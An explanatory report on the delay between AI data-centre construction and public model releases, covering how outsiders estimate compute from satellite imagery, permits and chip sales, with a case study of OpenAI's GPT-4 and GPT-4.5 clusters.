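# The delay between AI data-centre construction and public model releases, and what it tells outside observers

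## From chip order to public model: the stages of the delay

AI companies train their models on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Building such a data centre takes a year or two, training a model in it takes some months more, and the company may then keep the working model to itself for a while. A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on one job. The hardware-to-release lag is the time from a cluster's first operation to the public release of a model trained on it. Lead time is longer, because it starts with the decision to acquire the computing power and ends when a model that uses it goes into service.

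People outside the companies have two kinds of evidence about how advanced AI is. The access signal is what they learn by using or testing a model that a company has made available. The infrastructure signal is what they learn about chips, power and buildings from sources such as sales figures, building permits and satellite images. The two signals refer to different dates, because a model released this week was trained on hardware that has been running for some time, while a half-built data centre is for models that nobody has begun to train.

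Hardware is also much harder to hide than a model, which is a set of numbers stored on a company's own machines. The research group Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that AI chips sit so close together and give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can spot it. Satellite images cannot show who uses the chips inside a finished building, and Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often do not know.

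Compute means both the computing power available for training and running AI models and the amount of calculation done with it. A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model. Its first and usually longest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills, partly through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Inference is running the trained model to answer people's requests. It uses the same kinds of chips as training, so a building full of chips could be intended for either.

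### The stages in order

The sequence begins with an order for chips, and outsiders can see demand rising in chip makers' accounts. By late October 2026, Nvidia, the leading supplier, had committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, some of it for its fiscal year 2030 and beyond, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Such totals cover the whole market and reveal little about which AI developer will get which chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes a single buyer very roughly half a year.

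Construction is the most public stage, because satellites photograph the site and local authorities hold the permits. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of a data centre in most US markets. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Getting electricity can take longer than constructing the building. Lovely cites a national average wait of four years, which would rule out a two-year project if every site depended on the grid from the first day. Some developers shorten the wait by building gas-fired power plants on site.

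The chips then have to be installed. Outsiders can see a finished roof with cooling and power equipment next to it, but they have to estimate when the chips inside start running. In its timelines of large US sites, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between the finished roof and first operation, and pushes the date back if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that chips start operating between half a quarter and two quarters after sale, with a middle estimate of about one quarter, but says that detailed evidence is lacking. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, once needed about three months for installation and had cut this to weeks by late 2025.

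New hardware can make the delay longer or shorter than these averages. Overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025. The next generation, Rubin, was faster to install. Nvidia said its largest customers needed about one month to bring the systems into production, half the time the previous generation had taken. Observer reported in *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) that Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026 and that racks were running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle by November. The date of first operation is also somewhat imprecise, because some companies count from the day a site draws power and others from the day a cluster comes online.

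From here on, outsiders see very little. Before a developer commits to a full-size training run, it tests ideas in smaller ones, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. This work takes up most of the research compute budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The length of this stage is hard to estimate because experiments go on all the time and can use older clusters while the new one is still being built. Several months is a fair guess for the work behind any one model.

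Pre-training has a clearer beginning and end, but outsiders learn the dates only if the company announces them or somebody leaks them. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that the run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, lasted 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI found that training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 of the largest language models since 2020. The same analysis puts the longest sensible run at about nine months, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones. A comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* suggests a simpler motive, that developers weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

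Post-training has no fixed length, because a developer can go back to the same pre-trained model and train it further. In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir_Nesov thinks that a single pre-trained model, made with the compute of late 2023 or very early 2024, probably became GPT-4o, then o3 and then GPT-5.1. OpenAI has not confirmed this outside inference. If it is right, a model released in late 2025 used pre-training that was almost two years old, and a new model name is weak evidence of a new cluster.

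Testing overlaps with post-training and gives a few outsiders their first access to the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects both figures from company and evaluator reports. An AI model did the research, and a human spot-checked it. The collection covers only cases with a disclosed duration, so they may not be typical.

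These tests fall within the holding period, the part of the delay when a model is trained and working but outsiders cannot use it. The company largely chooses how long this lasts. According to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its pre-training, and kept o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, secret for about ten months. They think competition has since shortened the wait. Buck guesses that working inside a leading company would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His guess covers safety methods and company politics as well as new models. He is a researcher who already hears a good deal of gossip, so someone without his contacts would be further behind.

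Release is the only stage everyone can see, though it does not happen everywhere at once. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by four American companies. Some of these releases reached the EU and the UK late or not at all.

The lag from first operation to release could range from four months, with three of pre-training and one for everything after it, to nineteen, with nine of pre-training and ten of waiting. Nvidia's chip generations allow a rough check. Sales of the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, began around the end of 2024. According to Nvidia, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was trained entirely on GB200 systems, whereas GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, still relied partly on the older Hopper generation. That makes about fourteen months from first sales to release, or eleven after subtracting three months for installation.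 One model from one developer is thin evidence, but it makes twelve months a reasonable round number for the arithmetic below.

### How much training a cluster can do

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, short for floating point operation: one multiplication or addition of two numbers, as Filan (2024) defines it in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the formula that connects hardware to training:

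training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second that a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

The H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, has a peak speed of about 9.9e14 (9.9 × 10¹⁴) FLOP per second for 16-bit calculations. At 40% utilisation, it delivers about 4e14. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so one H100 delivers about 1e21 FLOP a month, a rule of thumb that appears in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*. A cluster of 100,000 delivers 1e26 FLOP a month and 3e26 in three months.

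An outsider can estimate the number of chips from the building and its power supply, and can look up their peak speed. Only the company knows the utilisation and the training time. Uncertainty about utilisation has a limited effect on the estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs, which puts the three-month example between 2.3e26 and 3.9e26. Time matters more, because a nine-month run uses three times as much compute as a three-month run on the same cluster. The uncertainty is much larger when both duration and hardware are known only from rumour. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 rests on second-hand reports, and Epoch AI puts it in a class where the true value may be about 31 times higher or lower. The formula also applies only if the chips are training a model. An outsider can therefore use a chip count to estimate the most training a company could do there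 in a given time, but not to tell whether it did any.

### The arithmetic of the lag

Suppose that a developer's stock of compute triples every year and that the lag is twelve months. OpenAI's stock, measured by electrical capacity, did roughly triple each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Under these assumptions, the models that the public can use today come from last year's stock, so an outsider who judges the industry by them sees what developers achieved with a third of the compute they now have.

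If the lag stays at twelve months, the hardware behind released models follows the same growth curve as the overall hardware stock, one year late, so it also triples every year. Released models therefore won't necessarily improve faster than before.

A changing lag does alter the steepness of the apparent growth curve. If the lag shrinks from twelve months to nine over a year, the hardware behind released models advances by fifteen months in that year, twelve from the passage of time and three from the shorter lag. The hardware therefore appears to have grown by a factor of 3 to the power of 15/12, or about 3.95. The table gives the same calculation for other changes in the lag.

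| Lag at start of year | Lag at end of year | Advance of the hardware behind released models | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 9 months | 2.28-fold |
| 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 3-fold |
| 12 months | 9 months | 15 months | 3.95-fold |
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 5.20-fold |

A company that starts releasing its models sooner can look from outside as if it has sped up construction, even when it hasn't. Holding models back for longer can have the opposite effect. The effect of a shorter lag is also temporary. Once the lag settles at nine months, growth returns to threefold a year. Because a lag can't fall below zero, a developer that starts with a twelve-month lag can gain at most one extra factor of three.

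The result is sensitive to the assumed tripling. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A stock growing at that rate would have been 40% of today's level a year ago. OpenAI's stock grew faster than its electricity use, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the stock rose from the equivalent of 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, about 4.5-fold. At that rate, the stock a year ago would have been 22% of today's. The calculation also assumes that final training runs take a steady share of the stock. A developer that moves chips from experiments or inference into one big run can train a much larger model without new construction, and outsiders would have no warning.

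Chips and buildings could be the better guide to how much compute developers will have in a year or two, while released models could show more about what developers can do with it. But a huge cluster may produce a disappointing model or be used for inference, and the best public model may be well behind the one its developer uses in-house. The way to find out how far to trust each signal is to compare what outsiders could see of particular clusters with the models trained on them, starting with the cluster that trained GPT-4.

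## How outsiders measure data centres and chips

Outsiders can estimate how much AI hardware exists by measuring data centres or by counting the chips that manufacturers sell. Epoch AI does both and publishes its methods, so its work is the clearest example. It opened its data-centre database to the public in November 2025 with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and a year later the database covered 99 sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but sells its results to companies. It adds that Epoch AI's public method covers the energy calculations but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. Other researchers can therefore check the calculations more easily than the interpretation of the images.

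### From satellite images to dates

Outsiders first have to find the sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database mentions company announcements, news reports and social media posts as starting points. These often give only a rough location. When the researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

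Observers can usually identify a data centre from above by the equipment around it, even though the building can look like a warehouse or a factory. They look for three things: cooling units with fans on top, a row of diesel generators for backup power and an electrical substation.

Once the researchers have found a site, they date three milestones. They date the start of construction to the first land clearing or building work that appears in images or local permits. Free satellite images cover each place roughly every three days, but they are blurry and clouds can hide the ground. Sharp images are more sporadic, so the start date is approximate.

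By default, Epoch AI assumes that a data centre reaches the second milestone, first operation, 150 days after the roof is finished. That is the typical time needed to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network, but nobody has measured it at each site. Epoch AI sometimes replaces the default with better evidence, such as an official document or thermal images from a drone.

The third milestone is the earliest date on which the evidence puts the site's total power at 1 gigawatt (GW) or more. A site can pass this threshold long before it is complete. Permits and images are snapshots, so the first one above 1 GW may already show 1.2 or 1.5 GW, which would mean the site reached 1 GW before the milestone date.

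In a June 2026 analysis of the largest sites, Epoch AI expects its dates for record-holding data centres to be within three months of the truth 80% of the time. For other sites, it allows a margin of six months. With a three-month error, a measured lag of twelve months, the figure assumed in the previous section, could really be nine or fifteen months, even if the model's release date is known exactly.

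### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. Its researchers identify the type of unit in a sharp image, count the fans and apply two formulas:

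IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most that the servers and other computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Without better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. With these values, mistaking a site's total power capacity for its IT power overstates IT power by 20 to 40%.

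For example, a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). As a separate check, a permit document lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, which gives a capacity of about 212 MW, less than 1% above the estimate from the image.

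Product specifications suggest that a site's real cooling capacity could be twice Epoch AI's estimate or half of it, mainly because the same unit removes more heat when its fans run faster. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as a power estimate from a known number of chips, its model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had tuned the model with the same reference data, so estimates for new sites may be less accurate. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value.

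The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistically high for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres are easy to underestimate because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of chips.

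Permits and company statements help to catch such errors. Operators need air-pollution permits for their diesel generators, and these permits list the number of generators and their power. Operators often install enough backup power to cover a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less, so counting only generators would underestimate how much power those sites use. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

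These errors look smaller when compared with the speed of construction. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, an error of a factor of two corresponds to seven months of growth, and an error of a factor of 1.4 corresponds to about three and a half months. An outsider can therefore misjudge a site's size quite badly and still know roughly which year's hardware it represents.

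### From megawatts to chips

Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so power alone does not show how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI converts its estimates into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed as the actual mix of chips. It uses the speed for 8-bit calculations, which for an H100 is about 2e15 FLOP per second, twice the 16-bit speed used earlier. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e.

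Outsiders do not know which chips most sites contain. Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was acquiring about one quarter earlier. For a Microsoft data centre that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. The assumed chip type greatly affects forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100e, and should have 395 MW and 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028. Its power would grow by two-thirds and its computing capacity 4.5-fold, so someone tracking only the electricity supply would miss most of the increase in computing capacity.

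The same conversion works for a whole company if it discloses its power capacity. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has done so over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI reported 1.9 GW for the end of 2025.

In a typical server, a chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, accounts for 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's other parts. A GB200 chip, from the Blackwell generation, accounts for 1,833 watts. Epoch AI multiplies both figures by 1.14 to cover the remaining computing equipment in the building, which gives 1,453 and 2,090 watts. A GB200 chip counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e). Dividing 1.9 GW by the watts per chip gives the number of chips, and multiplying that by the H100e per chip gives the total in H100e.

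| Chips assumed to use the 1.9 GW | Watts per chip | H100e per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Hopper | 1,453 | 1.00 | 1.31 million H100e |
| Only GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 2.30 million H100e |
| 1.48 Hopper chips for each Blackwell chip | 1,710 on average | 1.62 on average | 1.80 million H100e |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so the older ones stay in use. Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year resemble what Nvidia sold around that time. If OpenAI got Nvidia's newest chips sooner than other customers did, the true total would be higher.

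The simplified table leaves out the even older A100 chips. Epoch AI's full model includes them and allows for errors in the disclosed figure. Its median is the 1.74 million H100e given earlier, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) rounds the median to about 1.7 million.

OpenAI did not make clear whether its 1.9 GW figure means IT power or total facility power. Epoch AI thinks IT power is about 90% likely, partly because the other reading would give a surprisingly low total of just over a million H100e. It also checked its estimate against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. This was $16.3 billion in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time would have paid for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year. The two methods agree well for the end of 2025 but less well for the end of 2024, when the spending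 method gives 506,000 H100e instead of 384,000. By that method, OpenAI's stock grew 3.2-fold in 2025 rather than 4.5-fold, so its growth rate is less certain than its size.

### From chip sales to operating chips

The second method starts with chip makers' financial accounts and doesn't require locating data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data describes how this works for Nvidia. The researchers take the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing products and divide it among chip models using its comments to investors. They then divide each model's revenue by an estimated price per chip to estimate how many were sold.

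The assumed price per chip is a large source of error. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from the accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. The finished model gives 4.3 million, a little above Huang's number. For Blackwell chips, it gives 2.54 million up to October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million he reported.

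Nvidia's chip sales are easy to estimate because the company publishes more than its competitors. Google does not disclose how many of its own chips it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and an estimated cost per chip. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's chips. For most estimates in its *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90% interval is roughly twice the bottom. The data also don't account for old chips being retired, though this matters little while recent sales make up most of the stock.

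Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. Not all of these chips were running, because sales figures count chips on delivery, before they are installed. If installation takes one quarter, only the chips sold by the end of September were running at the end of December, or about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, only those sold by the end of June were running, or about 12 million H100e.

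The two totals differ by more than twice OpenAI's estimated stock of 1.74 million H100e. That stock is about 11% of the larger total and 14.5% of the smaller one, so how dominant OpenAI appears depends on the total used.

The most useful direct evidence is that CoreWeave's installation time fell from about three months to weeks. This favours the shorter delay, but chip makers may record a sale before a company like CoreWeave receives the hardware. Nvidia, for example, sells many chips to server manufacturers, which then have to build the servers and ship them to the data centre.

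Even an accurate typical delay can give the wrong number of running chips if some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI imagines a case in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year while customers install the rest almost immediately. Suppose total sales to date tripled over that year, as they did in 2025, to 20 million H100e. An analyst who applied the typical one-year delay to every chip would estimate that 6.7 million were running. The true number would be 11.1 million, because a third of the chips sold that year would already be running.

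Later chip sales offer a partial check on the delay. Customers who could not install their chips would eventually stop ordering more, so continued strong sales suggest that there was no severe installation bottleneck in the recent past. However, customers might stockpile chips for a while to keep their place in the queue, so sales would be slow to reveal a new bottleneck.

### How fast the stock is growing

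The previous section's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year for the computing power of chips sold each quarter comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Juniewicz and You (Epoch AI, October 2026). The rate in 2023 was about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the evidence was not statistically significant. A pause between chip generations could also explain the apparent slowdown, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

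Earlier in 2026, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated faster growth, at about 3.3-fold a year. That estimate covers the total stock of chips since 2022, including the surge of 2023, whereas the October figure covers new sales since 2024. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock should settle near the same rate. It was already close between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, when the peak 8-bit computing power of all chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold.

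That number comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI report of November 2026. Li estimated how many requests the world's chips could serve at once if they were running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the calculation assumes that each request comes with about 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. Such work depends on the size and speed of a chip's memory as well as how fast it calculates. By this measure, a GB300, a later Blackwell chip, has eight times the capacity of an H200, the last of the main Hopper chips.

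These capacities are calculated. In a test with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of its calculated capacity. If other chips fall short by a similar proportion, the calculated growth rate would still be about right. The H100e is a sensible unit for the size of a possible training run, but it would have missed much of the increase in how many agents the same chips could run.

Growth can be very uneven from quarter to quarter. Epoch AI reported in November that the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom delivered doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones. Broadcom's third-quarter deliveries alone had more computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

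### What the measurements miss

Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centres tracked by satellite covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the calculation compares estimates for data centres with estimates of chip sales, so it includes the errors in both.

The share was 26% at the end of March. It rose partly because the researchers added more sites, so an outsider can't treat growth in the database as growth in the world's hardware. Most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller data centres, in sites outside the United States and in buildings that opened before 2024. The few very large sites are harder to overlook, and they matter more than the total for estimating how large a training run could be. The biggest is currently Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, at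 about 1.5 million H100e.

Neither method reliably shows who is using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and the arrangement for a particular building is often secret. The database lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry as speculative. Estimates for whole companies are uncertain for the same reason. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100e, mostly because it isn't clear how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and other products. For SpaceXAI, which used most of its own hardware at the time and had announced its chip counts, the range is only 0.55 to 0.70 million.

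A data centre's user can also change. Anthropic began renting the older Colossus 1 in May 2026, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user even in the rows for 2024, when SpaceXAI, then called xAI, was the only user. Anyone matching an old model with the hardware behind it has to find out who was using the data centre at the time.

Outsiders find it even harder to tell what the chips are doing. Reports about OpenAI's finances show that it divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference, but satellite images of its data centres can't show that split. The largest data centre also may not contain the largest training cluster, because a developer may use one site for several separate jobs or connect several sites for one job. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically draw an average of 60 to 80% of their power capacity, so part of the measured capacity is idle or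 under maintenance at any moment.

Outsiders can't judge the quality of the training data, the algorithms or the finished model from hardware measurements. A failed training run can use as much electricity and give off as much heat as one that produces the best model available.

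## Microsoft's clusters and OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI trained GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 on supercomputers Microsoft had built. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, so many outsiders expected GPT-5 to be another huge step up. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The disappointing reception of both models persuaded some commentators and people in Washington that AI progress was slowing.

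### GPT-4

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety, so outsiders had to rely on leaks. In July 2023, four months after the release, SemiAnalysis published a detailed account, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. A later SemiAnalysis article gives about 20,000 A100s and a total of 2.15e25 FLOP.

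Both chip counts fit that total, because each implies a normal utilisation for a large training run. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12e14 FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 90 to 100 days could do 6.1e25 to 6.7e25 FLOP. Reaching 2.15e25 FLOP in that time would require 32 to 35% utilisation with 25,000 chips, or 40 to 44% with 20,000.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reaches nearly the same total from the model's reported size. Training takes about six FLOP per token for each active parameter (an adjustable number in the model that is used to process that token). With 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, the total is 2.2e25 FLOP. The reports of the model's size and of its hardware may go back to the same leak, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

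The dates are firmer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison's *Tuesday, 14th March 2023* (2023), says the company spent six months aligning the model, or adjusting its behaviour. A training run of 90 to 100 days ending in August would have started between late April and early June 2022. The chips therefore began work on GPT-4 nine to eleven months before the public could use it, and the pre-trained model already existed for about seven of those months. If the cluster did other work first, the total delay between the hardware starting work and the model's release was longer.

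Outsiders could use GPT-4 four months before a detailed account of the hardware behind it appeared. That account came too late to provide the early warning of new models that hardware is supposed to give.

### The larger machine and GPT-4.5

Microsoft was much more open about the next machine. In May 2024 it announced that it had built a massive supercomputer to train GPT-4's successor (Lockwood, 2026, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*). Glenn Lockwood designed AI training clusters at Microsoft and spent about a year supporting the training of a very large model there.

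Epoch AI links GPT-4.5 to Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, based partly on satellite images. It estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP, or 6 to 27 times the total for GPT-4.

OpenAI aimed to train GPT-4.5 with ten times GPT-4's compute. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* collects remarks from a company discussion of the training, in which OpenAI's staff explained that each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase in compute. A tenfold increase over GPT-4 is halfway to GPT-5, since two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one.

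In the same discussion, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company could not get enough compute in one cluster and had to train across several. An outsider who measured only the best-known site could therefore have missed part of the hardware.

At the end of 2024, the forum writer Vladimir_Nesov forecast that models trained on this generation of hardware would start coming out almost immediately and be everywhere in 2025. He expected them to be trained with 2e26 to 6e26 FLOP, up to 30 times as much as GPT-4. He thought that no training cluster before 2024 had been much larger than 30,000 H100s, enough for about 1e26 FLOP in four months. Several companies had since built systems of around 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and these had existed for more than six months.

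GPT-4.5 came out about two months later, on 27 February 2025, nine months after Microsoft's announcement. Its estimated training compute overlaps with his range. If the run began when Microsoft announced the machine, about four to six months were left for post-training, testing and anything else. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave another reason for the long gap after GPT-4. He said the company had been concentrating on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. GPT-4.5's knowledge of the world ended in October 2023, so parts of the model were already about 16 months old at release.

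A shortage of chips also limited the release of GPT-4.5. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got the model in ChatGPT on the first day, because OpenAI lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone else.

OpenAI soon began to withdraw GPT-4.5. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gave developers three months' notice that on 14 July it would remove the model from the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Paying ChatGPT users could still choose GPT-4.5 for almost a year after that date, although Lockwood writes that the public could no longer use it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced in May 2026 that OpenAI would remove it from ChatGPT on 27 June, but OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* gives the actual date as 26 June. GPT-4.5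 was therefore available for four and a half months in the API and sixteen months in ChatGPT.

### Was GPT-4.5 a failure of scaling?

Scaling here means making models better by training larger ones on more data with more compute. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had originally intended GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5 but never got the across-the-board improvement that the name would have implied. Chen said it performed as OpenAI had projected a GPT-4.5 would. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI methods, called it "a nothing burger". OpenAI seemed unsure as well. On launch day it stated in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, then deleted the line a few hours later.

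OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
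| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all five tests, some of them easily. But o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on three of them, and by a wide margin in mathematics. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and would have seen that as a disaster.

GPT-4.5 also compared badly on price. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, lists $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was therefore 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output. Lockwood also gives a figure of 15 times, but for input, using a version of GPT-4o that cost $5. Prices per token make reasoning models look cheaper than they are, because these models produce many more tokens for each answer. But o3-mini was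 about 50 times cheaper per token than GPT-4.5, so it could use many extra tokens and still cost less.

These figures show that pre-training a bigger model had become an expensive way to get better results, but not that it had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests whether it had, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other in 2024. Because the models came out so close together, the analysis assumes that they differ mainly in pre-training compute. It fits a curve relating compute to test scores, extends it to ten times GPT-4's compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 scores on or above the curve.

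A second version of the calculation starts from GPT-4's scores and assumes that better training methods made a given amount of compute four times as effective each year. That would be a 16-fold gain over two years, so ten times the compute would have the effect of 160 times as much. The result is about the same as in the first version.

Models from different companies are hard to compare in this way. A commenter on the analysis points out that post-training had improved between generations, and that developers may have aimed it at these tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of post-training from that of scale without the pre-trained model. The tenfold figure also comes from OpenAI's own description of the project. Still, the analysis is better evidence about scaling than launch-day reactions are, because it compares GPT-4.5's performance with what would be expected from its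 compute.

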